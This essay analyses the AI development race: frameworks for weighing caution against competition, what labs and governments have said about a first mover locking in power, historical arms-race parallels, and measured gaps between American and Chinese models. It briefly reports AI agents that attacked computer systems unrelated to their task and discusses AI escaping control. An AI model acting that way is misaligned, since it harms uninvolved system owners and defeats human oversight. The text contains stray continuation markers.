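In *How to make the best of the most important century?* (2021), Holden Karnofsky, who then ran a large philanthropic foundation, describes two ways for people who care about the long run to think about advanced AI. In the "caution" frame, the worst outcomes come from developing the technology too hastily, so the priority is to relieve the pressure to race. In the "competition" frame, which governments and companies lead matters most, since they will make the decisions that follow. The caution frame concerns the difference between 85% and 95% in the first example, and the competition frame concerns v.

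People in one frame discourage investment in AI and work for trust between the great powers, while people in the other try to speed up the countries or labs they favour. Karnofsky thought the choice between the frames depended heavily on how hard it is to build AI that does what its developers intend. He cited an informal survey sent to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. Respondents' estimates of the chance that AI not doing what its developers intended would drastically worsen the future ranged from below 5% to above 95%.

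That disagreement can by itself decide whether someone races. Take two people who have the same values and both think the rival's future would be 70% as good as their own (v = 0.7). The first believes that haste lowers the chance of safety only from 99.5% to 99%. Racing is then better whenever v is below about 0.995, so this person races. The second believes that haste lowers the chance from 80% to 40%. Racing is then better only when v is below 0.5, so this person yields.

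Karnofsky took both frames seriously but expected people to overrate competition. He thought they find helping the good side beat the bad side more exciting than preventing an impersonal disaster, are too sure which side is good, and can get rich by speeding up a favoured developer. He added that a cautious person might still want to hurry at first, so that one country gains a large enough lead to slow down later. That plan depends on rivals not speeding up in response.

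By 2025 Karnofsky was working at Anthropic, a leading AI company. His wife is its president, which gives him a large financial stake. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded that July, he rejects the idea that all developers wish they could slow down and hurry only because the others do. He says too many of them don't believe in the danger or are willing to accept it. He would expect only a slight slowdown if everyone who shared his fears left the industry. He thinks the remaining companies would be delighted, because they could hire more easily and would have a better chance of winning.

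If he is right about them, the race is not a prisoner's dilemma. A developer that thinks the danger is small may prefer racing to a joint pause, even if it is assured that the others would pause too. The companies that fear the danger must then decide how to respond to rivals that will race regardless.

Karnofsky's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, raised two objections. The first was that restraint by one developer might have slowed the others around 2019 to 2021, when there were only a few leading developers and their heads were more worried. Karnofsky partly accepts this, though he thinks the slowdown would have been moderate and that safety researchers could have done less with the time then. The second was that some executives may be more frightened in private than they admit. Karnofsky doubts this, and the recent calls by heads of AI companies to pace development are only weak evidence for it.

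There is a good case for having a careful company near the front of the AI race. Karnofsky says such a company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators could later require, and find out what the most advanced systems can do. If it attracts good staff by being responsible, its competitors have a reason to become more responsible too.

The benefit of taking part depends largely on how the careful company affects its rivals, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose the rivals' systems would be safe 70% of the time and the careful company's 90% of the time, and the careful company has a one-in-five chance of winning. By taking part, it raises the overall chance of a safe outcome from 70% to 74%. If its presence makes the rivals hurry and their safety falls by more than five points, it has done harm. If the rivals instead copy its methods and gain five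 points, the overall chance rises to 78%. The company can do this good even if it loses, because the rivals are four times as likely to win and an extra point of safety in their systems therefore counts four times as much. It needs to be close enough to the front for others to take its methods seriously, but that is a weaker reason for speed than the belief that it must win.

### What the actor wants from the future

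How good a rival's victory looks also depends on the actor's goals. Some goals are satiable, meaning that limited resources would fulfil them almost completely. Wanting everyone alive to have a long, healthy and free life is one example. Other goals are insatiable, so someone who wants as many happy minds as possible will always find twice the resources twice as good.

An actor with satiable goals could do well under a very rich winner that gave away only a tiny share of its wealth. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn calculate that if the world economy grew 50- to 75-fold, 5% of it would pay every person $40,000 a year. An even richer state might give everyone on Earth an excellent life with 0.1% of its output. It would then matter little whether that state gave 0.1% or 10%, but it would matter if it gave nothing. They call this minimal generosity "epsilon-magnanimity", after the mathematical symbol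 for a tiny quantity.

For such an actor, v depends mostly on the chance g that the rival would be minimally generous. If a generous rival's future would be as good as the actor's own, and an ungenerous rival's half as good, then v = 0.5 + 0.5g. In the first example, where racing is 85% safe and yielding is 95% safe, this actor should yield if g is above 79%.

The engineer Eric Drexler made a related argument in a talk, *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* (Drexler, 2018), and developed it in a 2024 essay of the same title. Suppose two countries each hold half of the world's resources and value every doubling of their own holdings equally. The table shows the value of each final share to a country, measured in doublings.

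| Final share | No growth | Thousandfold growth |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | +0.8 | +10.8 |
| 50% | 0 | +10.0 |
| 10% | −2.3 | +7.6 |

Without growth, one country can gain only at the other's expense, but with thousandfold growth, a country left with a tenth still gets about 70% of the benefit that the country with nine-tenths gets. A fight over the difference could leave both with nothing. The 70% figure assumes that every doubling of wealth is equally valuable, which Drexler thinks overstates the temptation to grab more, because most people would care less about doubling a vast windfall than about doubling their present wealth.

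Drexler acknowledges that the argument has limits, because more resources can't give everyone the highest status or satisfy a wish for power over others. He adds that a country may fear a richer neighbour will use its wealth to attack, though he believes defences could make unequal holdings safe. The table also assumes that the loser gets something, but in a strict winner-take-all contest the loser gets nothing, so growth doesn't help it.

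Most people's desire for power also seems satiable. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn remark that most would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten lives and a 90% chance of controlling none. Such people have reason to prefer rights that are guaranteed whoever wins over a gamble on winning themselves.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) shows how a satiable goal can be largely met with little loss to an insatiable one. In its example, digital minds get far more well-being than humans do from the same resources. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total well-being, would give them everything, while most humans would want everything for humans. If the digital minds got 99.99% of a vastly richer world and humans got 0.01%, the utilitarian would have about 99.99% of the best possible outcome. Shulman and Bostrom guess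 that ordinary humans would find this at least 90% as good as having everything.

If the shares are reversed, the utilitarian gets almost nothing, and v is 0.0001. An actor that values the future in proportion to the resources used for its goal would yield in the first example only if it could count on about 89% of them. Two such actors with different goals can't both get that much. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) notes that two value systems of this kind gain little from trading unless the same resources can serve both. By contrast, people with ordinary ideas of a good life could take the Milky Way and leave every other reachable galaxy to the utilitarians, and both groups would get nearly all they wanted.

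Forethought also observes that goals on this cosmic scale are rare today, and that the people who hold them are unusually likely to be altruists. Someone who wants to fill the galaxies with happy lives may therefore find losing the race harder to accept than a selfish person who would be content with a comfortable life under almost any winner. But this kind of altruist doesn't need to own the galaxies, so if a rival wants to use them the same way, v is 1 and safety is the only reason left to race.

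Doubt about one's own values also narrows the gap, but it may not be enough to make an actor yield. Suppose an actor thinks the rival's future is worth a tenth of its own if its own values are right, and the reverse if the rival's values are right. If it is certain of its own values, v is 0.1. If it is 70% confident, v rises to about 0.5, still well below the 0.89 at which it would yield. Its confidence would have to fall below about 53% for it to do so. (This assumes the stakes are equally large under both sets of values, which is debatable.) Doubt on the winner's part may help more. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn argue that a dominant actor that thinks other moral views might be right could satisfy many of them while giving up very little. An actor that expects its rival to have such doubts has less reason to fear losing.

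Forethought warns that when value systems trade, one party could extract concessions by threatening to create whatever another most hates, such as large numbers of suffering animals. If anyone carried out such threats, even with a small part of the world's resources, the future would lose most of its value to some people. An actor that expects this from its rival may put v below zero, meaning that it prefers extinction to losing.

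Trade also requires each side to have something to offer. An actor that believes the winner will take everything expects to have nothing to bargain with if it loses, so it has to make a deal while the outcome is still uncertain. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* suggests that describing a compromise is easy, but that stopping the stronger party from trampling the weaker one afterwards is hard. Forethought expects superintelligence to make unbreakable contracts possible, but that technology may arrive only once one side has won and no longer needs a contract.

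## Have labs and governments acted on this belief?

Some founders and current leaders of major AI companies have written that the first developer of AGI could hold lasting power, and a few wrote this privately years before most politicians took an interest. Governments have mostly talked about leadership and military strength, and have rarely claimed that an advantage would be permanent.

### OpenAI's founding emails

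OpenAI began partly as an attempt to keep Google from developing advanced AI first. In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". Google had bought DeepMind, a London AI lab, the year before. Altman suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a non-profit. The exchange became public through Musk's later lawsuit against Altman and OpenAI. *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* collects it with other released messages.

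Within months, fear of DeepMind was affecting budgets. In November 2015 Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, so that OpenAI would not sound hopeless beside Google and Facebook. When co-founder Greg Brockman asked the following February how far to raise pay offers, Musk told him to go higher and said a DeepMind victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy". A few days earlier, Musk had guessed that DeepMind's chance of building such a mind would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He had also written that it is far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. Overestimating a rival gives a lab more reason to hurry, which is a problem when the danger is shared, though the rule is sensible for a business that risks only its own money.

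By 2017 OpenAI's founders were planning to win the race themselves. In July, co-founder Ilya Sutskever asked to expand the company's stock of graphics processors from 600 to 5,000 as soon as possible and to secure an "overwhelming hardware advantage", perhaps through exclusive access to a start-up's chip. With enough money, he wrote, OpenAI had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born". He came close to saying that whoever develops AGI first will determine the future.

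Two months later Brockman and Sutskever applied the same reasoning to Musk, who was asking for a majority stake, initial control of the board and the chief executive post. They told him in a letter that this could end in his "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They shared his fear that Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, might create an "AGI dictatorship", and thought it foolish to set up a company in which Musk could do the same. OpenAI (2024) published the letter in response to his lawsuit. By its account, it rejected his terms, he resigned as co-chair in February 2018, and he started a competitor, xAI, in March 2023.

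Distrust of a possible winner therefore led people to found more competing labs. OpenAI set out to rival Google, and people who had left OpenAI founded both Anthropic and xAI. In March 2016, Brockman argued for having several developers because many AI agents with about the same capability can keep any one bad actor in check. This reduces the danger of a single ruler, but in most of the race models, including that of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, extra competitors raise the risk of a disaster unless enmity is very low.

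OpenAI's founders also saw the danger of a reckless race. In January 2018 Brockman wrote to Musk, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies", and said that OpenAI should not be willing to destroy the world in a close race. The same message proposed growing from 100 staff at the end of that year to 900 two years later, and building a massive data centre. In March 2019 OpenAI created a company that could take outside investment with capped returns. Altman later said that this arrangement let the board cancel all equity if safety required it. In the emails, the founders committed to avoiding a reckless race and planned to stay in front, but they wrote little about what OpenAI would do if these goals conflicted.

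Private letters are better evidence of belief than lobbying papers, but these letters are also biased. Altman and Brockman wanted Musk's money and knew what he feared, and both sides later used the letters to support their cases in court.

### Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's public case

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, publicly made nearly the whole argument in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thought AGI was plausible by 2027. He expected automated AI research to then compress years of progress into one, producing a superintelligence that would give its owner a decisive economic and military advantage. He discussed permanence mainly in relation to dictators. Every past dictatorship has been vulnerable to revolt, defection or defeat, but he argued that a ruler with superintelligent surveillance and loyal machine police could remove nearly all of those threats.

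Aschenbrenner wanted labs to guard their secrets much more closely and expected the US government to take over advanced AI development by 2027 or 2028. He valued a lead partly because a country two years ahead, unlike one two months ahead, would have time to pause for safety. After publishing his forecast, he set up an investment fund based on it. The fund shows that he took rapid progress seriously, but it is weak evidence that he believes in lock-in, since shares in chip and power companies can rise even if no one gains lasting control of the world.

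Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued in a series of essays that democracies should lead in AI. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, deny them to adversaries, and offer the benefits of AI to countries that joined. He hoped this might produce an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the West's position after the Soviet collapse. Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence* also interprets the essay as foreseeing the possible long-term hegemony of Western democracies.

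In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, published in January 2025, Amodei argued for strict controls on chip exports to China. He expected AI smarter than almost all humans to need millions of chips and to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027. If China could not get the chips, he argued, only the United States and its allies would have such AI, and they might turn a temporary lead into a "durable advantage" because AI can help build better AI. If China could get them, he thought it might devote more of its talent and industry to military uses and take a commanding lead "not just for AI but for everything". He added in a footnote that he wanted to deny China military dominance, not the medical or economic benefits of AI.

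Anthropic's *2028* (2026) repeats much of this but is more cautious about how the race ends. It advocates trying to "lock in a 12-24 month lead", which is far short of the near-permanent control that "lock-in" usually means. It denies that there is a finish line after which one side has conclusively won, and predicts a continuing contest in which model quality, domestic adoption, sales abroad and political stability all matter. But it also argues that more computing power leads to better algorithms, which in turn produce a durable lead.

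They warn that a neck-and-neck race would push companies to release models without prudent testing and make governments reluctant to regulate. Armstrong and colleagues' model supports this warning when capabilities are public, because the leader's level of safety rises with its lead. But a larger lead helps only if the leader uses it to be more cautious, and it may frighten the other side.

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower growth in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to its task. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) reports that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as American companies are ahead, because China could "militarily dominate democracies" if it took the lead, for example with AI-driven drones.

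That limit matters because Amodei thinks an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. In May, Anthropic had estimated that American systems were "at least several months" ahead. If the lead was six months, slowing down by that much would provide at most half of the one-year minimum he wants. The rest would require a longer lead or an agreement with China, and he proposes to pursue both. He still wants to slow down, but his belief about the consequences of coming second determines the conditions under which he would do so.

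Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also rejected the idea that Anthropic exists to rush out safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He wants the company to show that careful practices are possible and to spread them by competing for staff and customers. By then Anthropic had begun giving outside evaluators access similar to that of its employees.

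Amodei's critics disagree with each other. Stefan Bauschard, who writes about AI and education, accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger without demonstrating it. He argues that a country might lead in solving mathematics problems but trail in factories, drones or energy, and that only a gap in some particular capability lets one side coerce the other. He also thinks Amodei contradicts himself by fearing that AI will escape human control while assuming that Chinese AI would faithfully serve the Chinese state. This is only partly a contradiction, because Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and treats military dominance as the result if they avoid them.

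In *The AGI Entente Delusion*, Max Tegmark, a physicist who campaigns against uncontrolled AI, argues that the entente strategy goes against the United States' own national security interests. He expects racing countries to reach AGI before anyone knows how to control it. Current Affairs objects to dividing the world into good democracies and bad autocracies when Amodei's company supplies the American military. Leavy (2026) criticizes the company from the opposite side in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, arguing that its pacing proposal is a mistake.

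### What Washington has claimed

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI as its leading recommendation. It wanted the government to sign long contracts with AI companies and give projects in the sector the highest priority for national defence. The comparison with the atomic bomb implies that the first country to build AGI would gain decisive power, but the commission did not argue that this power would last.

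The closest thing to a Manhattan Project that followed was the Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched in November 2025 for a different purpose. Its founding order compares its urgency with that of the wartime project and instructs the Department of Energy to apply AI to scientific research. A government could want such a programme without believing in lock-in.

The White House published its AI action plan, *Winning the Race*, in July 2025. According to the plan, whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards and gain economic and military benefits, and the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The plan thus ties these benefits to the size of an industry rather than to crossing some threshold first. Its measures include faster permits for data centres, fewer regulations, exports of American AI to allies, tighter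 enforcement of chip export controls, and research on making AI systems more reliable and understandable.

A year later, the official vocabulary had changed more than the argument had. Stan (2026), in *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, reports that Trump told the United Nations in September that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and promised to encourage the technology rather than rein it in. China's foreign ministry replied that it "attaches importance" to the new term, according to CNA's *China says it 'respects' Trump's 'super intelligence' switch from AI* (2026). Because the administration uses the phrase for all AI, an official's use of it does not by itself express a view about machines that surpass people or about who will control them.

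Grand statements by heads of state are an unreliable guide to what their governments do. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told Russian students that whoever leads in AI will rule the world, about as plain a statement of the belief as any leader has made, but Russia has never been near the front of the race.

### What Beijing has claimed

China's 2017 national plan aimed to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. At OpenAI, Musk forwarded a news report on the plan to Brockman and Sutskever. He commented that China would "do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop", and gave this as another reason to change the non-profit's course. Brockman agreed and listed a for-profit company as the next step, followed at some unknown date by a government project.

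The plan set targets for a broad industry, and later Chinese policy has focused more on practical use. In August 2025 the State Council, China's cabinet, published its "AI Plus" programme, which aims for over 70% penetration of new AI devices and agents by 2027 and over 90% by 2030. A month earlier Premier Li Qiang had proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI and warned against letting the technology become exclusive to a few countries and companies. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in sharing, so such speeches do not show that Beijing would share if it were ahead.

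Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, describes the United States as running sprints and China as running a marathon. He thinks the Trump administration cares most about who reaches superintelligence first, while Beijing cares about jobs, misuse, cyber risks and political stability. But his evidence gives little reason to expect a joint slowdown. In his account, Beijing does not intend to slow down, and tells the Americans that they are welcome to slow their own AI development if their systems frighten them.

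Chinese companies are harder to classify. In *Trump on superintelligence*, jacquesthibs (2026) has the impression that they take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence. He also reports that the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that Tencent's chief AI scientist regards self-improving AI as a very plain idea. Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in 2025 that AGI was only a beginning and that superintelligence was the ultimate goal. Chinese developers are therefore interested in at least the first step toward lock-in, building the technology, but this does not show that they expect the first builder to rule.

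Anthropic sees Beijing's intentions as more threatening. It points to the tens of billions of dollars that China has put into AI and chips, and to Chinese military strategists who see "intelligentized" forces as a way to overtake the United States. This is good evidence of military ambition, though a country can want better drones and cyberweapons without expecting a permanent victory.

Official concern about catastrophe has meanwhile become more explicit. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that after an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that conflict with human expectations and threaten human survival. The article did not call for slowing down, and jacquesthibs notes that some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy. Four days later, after meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, Trump said that the two had agreed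 on "joint guardrails". China's short record of the meeting added little detail.

The difference in goals would make a race easier to avoid only if both governments acted on it. In the RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, a race can start even if only one country expects the loser to be badly off, so China could end up in a race for supremacy that it didn't want.

The next table sorts the main statements by what they say a leader would gain.

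| Statement | Commercial or technical lead | Military or political dominance | Permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's founders, emails of 2015–2018 | yes | yes | hinted at |
| Aschenbrenner, 2024 | yes | yes | yes, for a dictator |
| Amodei, *Machines of Loving Grace*, 2024 | yes | yes | hoped for |
| Amodei, January 2025 | yes | yes | possible |
| Anthropic, May 2026 | yes | yes | durable lead, but no finish line |
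| Amodei's passage on China, quoted by Bauschard, September 2026 | yes | yes | not claimed |
| US-China commission, 2024 | implied | implied | not claimed |
| US action plan, 2025 | yes | yes | not claimed |
| China's national plan, 2017 | yes | security uses, but no claim of dominance | not claimed |
| China's "AI Plus" programme, 2025 | yes | not claimed | not claimed |

Almost all claims that the winner's dominance would be permanent come from people connected with American AI companies, so the budgets and regulations of the two governments are poor evidence that either believes in lock-in. Milder claims can still do harm, since a government that expects a rival to dominate it for thirty years also has a reason to race.

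### The uses of race language

Talk of an AI race can do harm even if the speaker does not mean it. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguish three dangers. Race rhetoric may make countries too insecure to deliberate carefully or talk to each other, an actual race may lead developers to neglect safety or states to fight, and a victory may concentrate power in the winner. On this view, an official who boasts of a coming victory may create the first danger before anyone knows whether winning would concentrate power. The paper urges researchers and officials to present AI as a shared project with shared benefits.

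In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, speeches about unchallenged dominance might force the leading country to accept a lower level of safety. When capabilities are public, the leader can keep its safety as high as Δ/e, its lead divided by the runner-up's enmity. If the lead is 0.3 and the enmity is 0.4, the leader can keep a safety level of 0.75. If the speeches frighten the runner-up and raise its enmity to 0.8, the same lead allows a safety level of only 0.375. The leader would then need twice the lead, 0.6, to be as safe as before.

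In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh accepts that the United States and China compete over AI but finds little evidence that the Chinese government is racing for superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage. He argues that the story of such a race developed mainly in the American debate and might bring about the race it describes. He wrote before *Qiushi* discussed an intelligence explosion, but that article's warning of extinction is not a statement that China intends to reach one first.

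In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2025) coins the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety oversight at home to win the AI race. The belief rests on three assumptions: that a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, that oversight slows development significantly, and that the speed gained adds more to national security than the oversight would have. Abiri rejects all three. He disputes the first by noting that the measured performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months. He also argues that clear rules can attract investment, and that deregulation would leave a country more exposed to disinformation, bioweapons and uncontrollable AI.

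In his examples, companies and politicians make the argument when they have something to gain from it. In February 2025 the White House asked for advice on its action plan, and at a summit in Paris that month Vice President Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. In its March reply to the White House, OpenAI warned of a Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google, in its reply, described a global competition that policy would decide. In May, the House of Representatives passed a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. Supporters said the United States would otherwise lose to China, but the Senate removed the moratorium by 99 votes to 1.

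Some people who use race language also support regulation. Amodei uses it to argue for chip controls, but also asks for compulsory audits and limits on self-improving AI. Politicians who want no rules can invoke China too, which suggests that invoking it does not by itself determine what someone proposes.

### Telling a motive from a justification

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, suggests that Amodei's beliefs have little effect on his actions. He thinks Amodei has a conscience and means what he writes, but puts commercial ambition first. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had described a $30 trillion market to investors. Karpf remarks that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. He adds that the proposals for pacing all benefit Anthropic, for example by requiring competitors to adopt tests that it already runs.

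Executives' statements alone can't show whether they race because they fear lock-in. Suppose nine in ten executives who race out of that fear would publicly warn about a rival's victory, and nine in ten who race for money would do the same because the warning pleases governments. The warning would then be no evidence of which motive an executive has. To tell the motives apart, an observer needs conduct that is likely under one and unlikely under the other.

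Accepting a loss is one example of such conduct. Amodei says that Anthropic has several times given up revenue or much of its commercial lead to act in line with its mission. Each case is stronger evidence if the sacrifice brought no competitive benefit. Anthropic's support for chip controls is therefore weak evidence, because the controls hold back its Chinese rivals. The same support from Nvidia would be stronger evidence, because Nvidia makes the chips and would lose sales.

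An actor's treatment of safer rivals also helps show whether its stated fear is sincere. As the case of the would-be saviour showed, someone who races to protect the world should be as willing to yield to a more careful developer as to beat a careless one. OpenAI's founders objected to Google and then to Musk as possible rulers, which fits a fear of domination by anyone. An actor that always feared whichever competitor was ahead of it in the market would be less convincing.

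OpenAI's own letter shows how fear of an AGI dictatorship can mix with financial motives. After discussing that danger, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that "the idea of financial return 2–3 years down the line" had driven their decisions during the negotiation. For weeks they had not pressed their concerns about control because they thought their own shares were good enough. Their fear was probably genuine, since they risked losing their biggest funder by raising it.

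A third test is whether an actor slows down when the rival it fears turns out to be weak, as it should if that fear is why it races. In January 2025, after the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models had come close to American ones, Amodei argued that chip controls were even more important than before. In May 2026 Anthropic saw signs that America's lead in computing power was widening, and argued for tightening the controls while the opportunity lasted. Both arguments may be right, since controls could protect a narrow lead and enlarge a wide one. But if good and bad news about China lead to the same recommendation, that recommendation is weak evidence about whether fear of China motivates it.

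### The German bomb and the missile gap

The third test can be applied to two twentieth-century races, because officials in each discovered that their rival was far behind. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* follows the physicist Leó Szilárd through one and the defence analyst Daniel Ellsberg through the other. Both worked on nuclear weapons or plans for using them because they feared a rival was ahead, and both later regretted what they had helped to build.

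Szilárd was a refugee from Nazi Germany, where chemists had recently discovered that uranium atoms could split. In August 1939 he drafted the letter in which Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about a possible German bomb. There was not yet a bomb industry with budgets and careers to protect, so fear of Germany best explains why he wrote it.

The rival was real but much weaker than he thought. In *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989), the historian Mark Walker describes how German army officials decided in early 1942 that nuclear weapons could not be ready in time to affect the outcome of the war. Germany kept a small programme of reactor research. The United States, by contrast, was about to place its project under army control.

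British intelligence had largely concluded by early 1944 that Germany had no large bomb project, and in November an American team found papers in Strasbourg that confirmed it. Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the American bomb, at the end of that year. He is the only scientist known to have quit the project on grounds of conscience. He later recalled that colleagues who stayed said they were curious to see whether the bomb would work, hoped to shorten the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the laboratory, testified in 1954 that its staff never worked harder to finish quickly than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb.

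The belief was a motive for starting the project, but by the time it proved false, the project no longer depended on it. Szilárd, however, changed course, and in July 1945 he organised a petition, signed by about 70 scientists, against using the bomb on Japan without first offering terms. It had no effect. No one can say what would have happened if Washington had learned the truth in 1942, before it built the factories, but fewer people would then have had a stake in finishing.

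The missile gap is a cleaner test because the correction came early in a new president's term. Ellsberg worked at RAND, where many analysts feared a Soviet surprise attack, and he accepted that the Soviet Union was ahead. According to his book *The Doomsday Machine* (2017), the head of the US Strategic Air Command still thought in August 1961 that the Soviets had about 1,000 intercontinental missiles. The national intelligence estimate of September 1961 put the number of Soviet launchers at 10 to 25, and Ellsberg says the true total was four.

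It is less clear whether John F. Kennedy believed in the missile gap when he attacked the Eisenhower administration over it. Christopher Preble's history *John F. Kennedy and the Missile Gap* (2004) shows how well the issue suited Kennedy's wider case that the government was spending too little on defence and letting the economy stagnate. Kennedy may have been sincere, since the intelligence was disputed in 1960. But in February 1961 his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters that there was no gap in the Soviet Union's favour.

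The build-up continued, and Kennedy's administration settled on 1,000 land-based Minuteman missiles and 656 missiles on submarines. Desmond Ball, a scholar of strategy, found in *Politics and Force Levels* (1980) that bargaining with Congress and the armed services strongly influenced these totals, and some White House advisers thought far fewer would do. Learning that the United States was ahead may have had a small effect, because Air Force commanders wanted several thousand Minutemen and McNamara refused. But a government building missiles only to close the gap would have had little reason to order so many once it knew it was ahead.

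Correcting the American belief also affected Soviet policy. In October 1961 McNamara's deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly how far ahead the United States was, which exposed Khrushchev's boasts as a bluff. Many historians think this exposed weakness was one of Khrushchev's reasons for sending missiles to Cuba the next year. The Soviet Union then expanded its arsenal, and by the early 1970s it had more intercontinental missiles than the United States.

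## Would the first developer really be able to fix the future?

Researchers can check part of the belief in lock-in by measuring how far ahead the leading AI developer is, much as American officials could count Soviet launchers to find out whether there was a missile gap. They can still only argue about whether a lead would bring dominance and whether that dominance could become permanent, because no developer has yet had a large enough lead to try.

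### How far ahead the leaders are

The research group Epoch AI combines many tests into one score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, OpenAI's best released model scored 159, Google's 157 and Anthropic's 156. Epoch AI reports that the highest score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, the spread between the three companies equaled less than three months of progress, and it was smaller than the uncertainty in each score.

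Chinese developers are further behind. Every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, and Epoch AI finds that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that this Chinese model, released in June, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from the previous December. GLM-5.2 is an open-weight model, so anyone can download and run it. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports a British government estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones in cyber skills by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

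In July the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which beat the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models in a test of front-end coding. Axios responded with an article titled *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026), but the commentator thezvi guessed in *On Kimi K3* that the model was about six months behind overall. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed it significantly below the newest frontier models in cyber skills.

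| Comparison | Date | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese models behind American ones, average (Epoch AI) | since 2023 | 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro behind the frontier (CAISI) | April 2026 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind its closest American match, overall (CAISI) | July 2026 | 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 behind its closest American match, cyber skills (CAISI) | July 2026 | 4 months |
| Kimi K3 behind the frontier (thezvi) | July 2026 | at least 4 months, probably 6 |
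| Open-weight models behind closed ones, overall (Epoch AI) | since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Open-weight models behind closed ones, cyber skills (Clark) | 2026 | 4 to 7 months |

Months are a rough measure of a lead because the frontier advances in jumps. The four-month gap that Epoch reports between open and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index, which is about seven months of progress at the average rate.

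Percentages are an even rougher measure. The Next Web's *Stanford’s AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026) reports an American lead of only 2.7%, although American private investment in AI is 23 times China's. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a figure of around 3%. But scores differ little on tests where most good models get close to full marks. In CAISI's results, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on a set of graduate-level science questions and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93%. On a test CAISI had kept private, which involved rewriting programs in a different language, they scored 42% and 80%.

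The United States has therefore led for more than three years, but its lead has remained a matter of months. Followers stay close partly because copying is easier than discovering. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that extra computing power and data may bring diminishing returns, which would make it harder to push the frontier forward than to catch up with it. A follower can also train its model on a better model's answers (distillation), and thezvi thinks this contributed to Kimi K3.

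Distillation only works on models that outsiders can use. If a lab kept its best system for its own research, followers could not distill it. The gaps in the table mostly compare released models, so they would no longer show how far ahead that lab was.

### Could AI research turn months into years?

People who expect a lasting lead think these measurements come from a period that is about to end. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* supports this view with growth rates. Each year, developers put about 4.5 times as much computing power into their largest training runs, better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result by a factor of three, and improvements made after training contribute perhaps another factor of three. Together, these amount to a more than 30-fold increase every year, while human research effort grows by less than 5%. Once AI systems do as much research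 as people do, total research effort would start to grow at a rate closer to that of AI. MacAskill and Moorhouse think this would probably produce a century of technological progress in under a decade. At ten times the present speed, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at today's pace.

The leader also pulls further ahead if each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Suppose one lab is six months ahead of another, each lab's next generation takes 12 months, and every later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader completes its fourth generation after 22.5 months, when its rival has completed only one. The leader is never more than one generation ahead if every generation takes 12 months, or if each takes longer than the last, as might happen if good ideas become harder to find.

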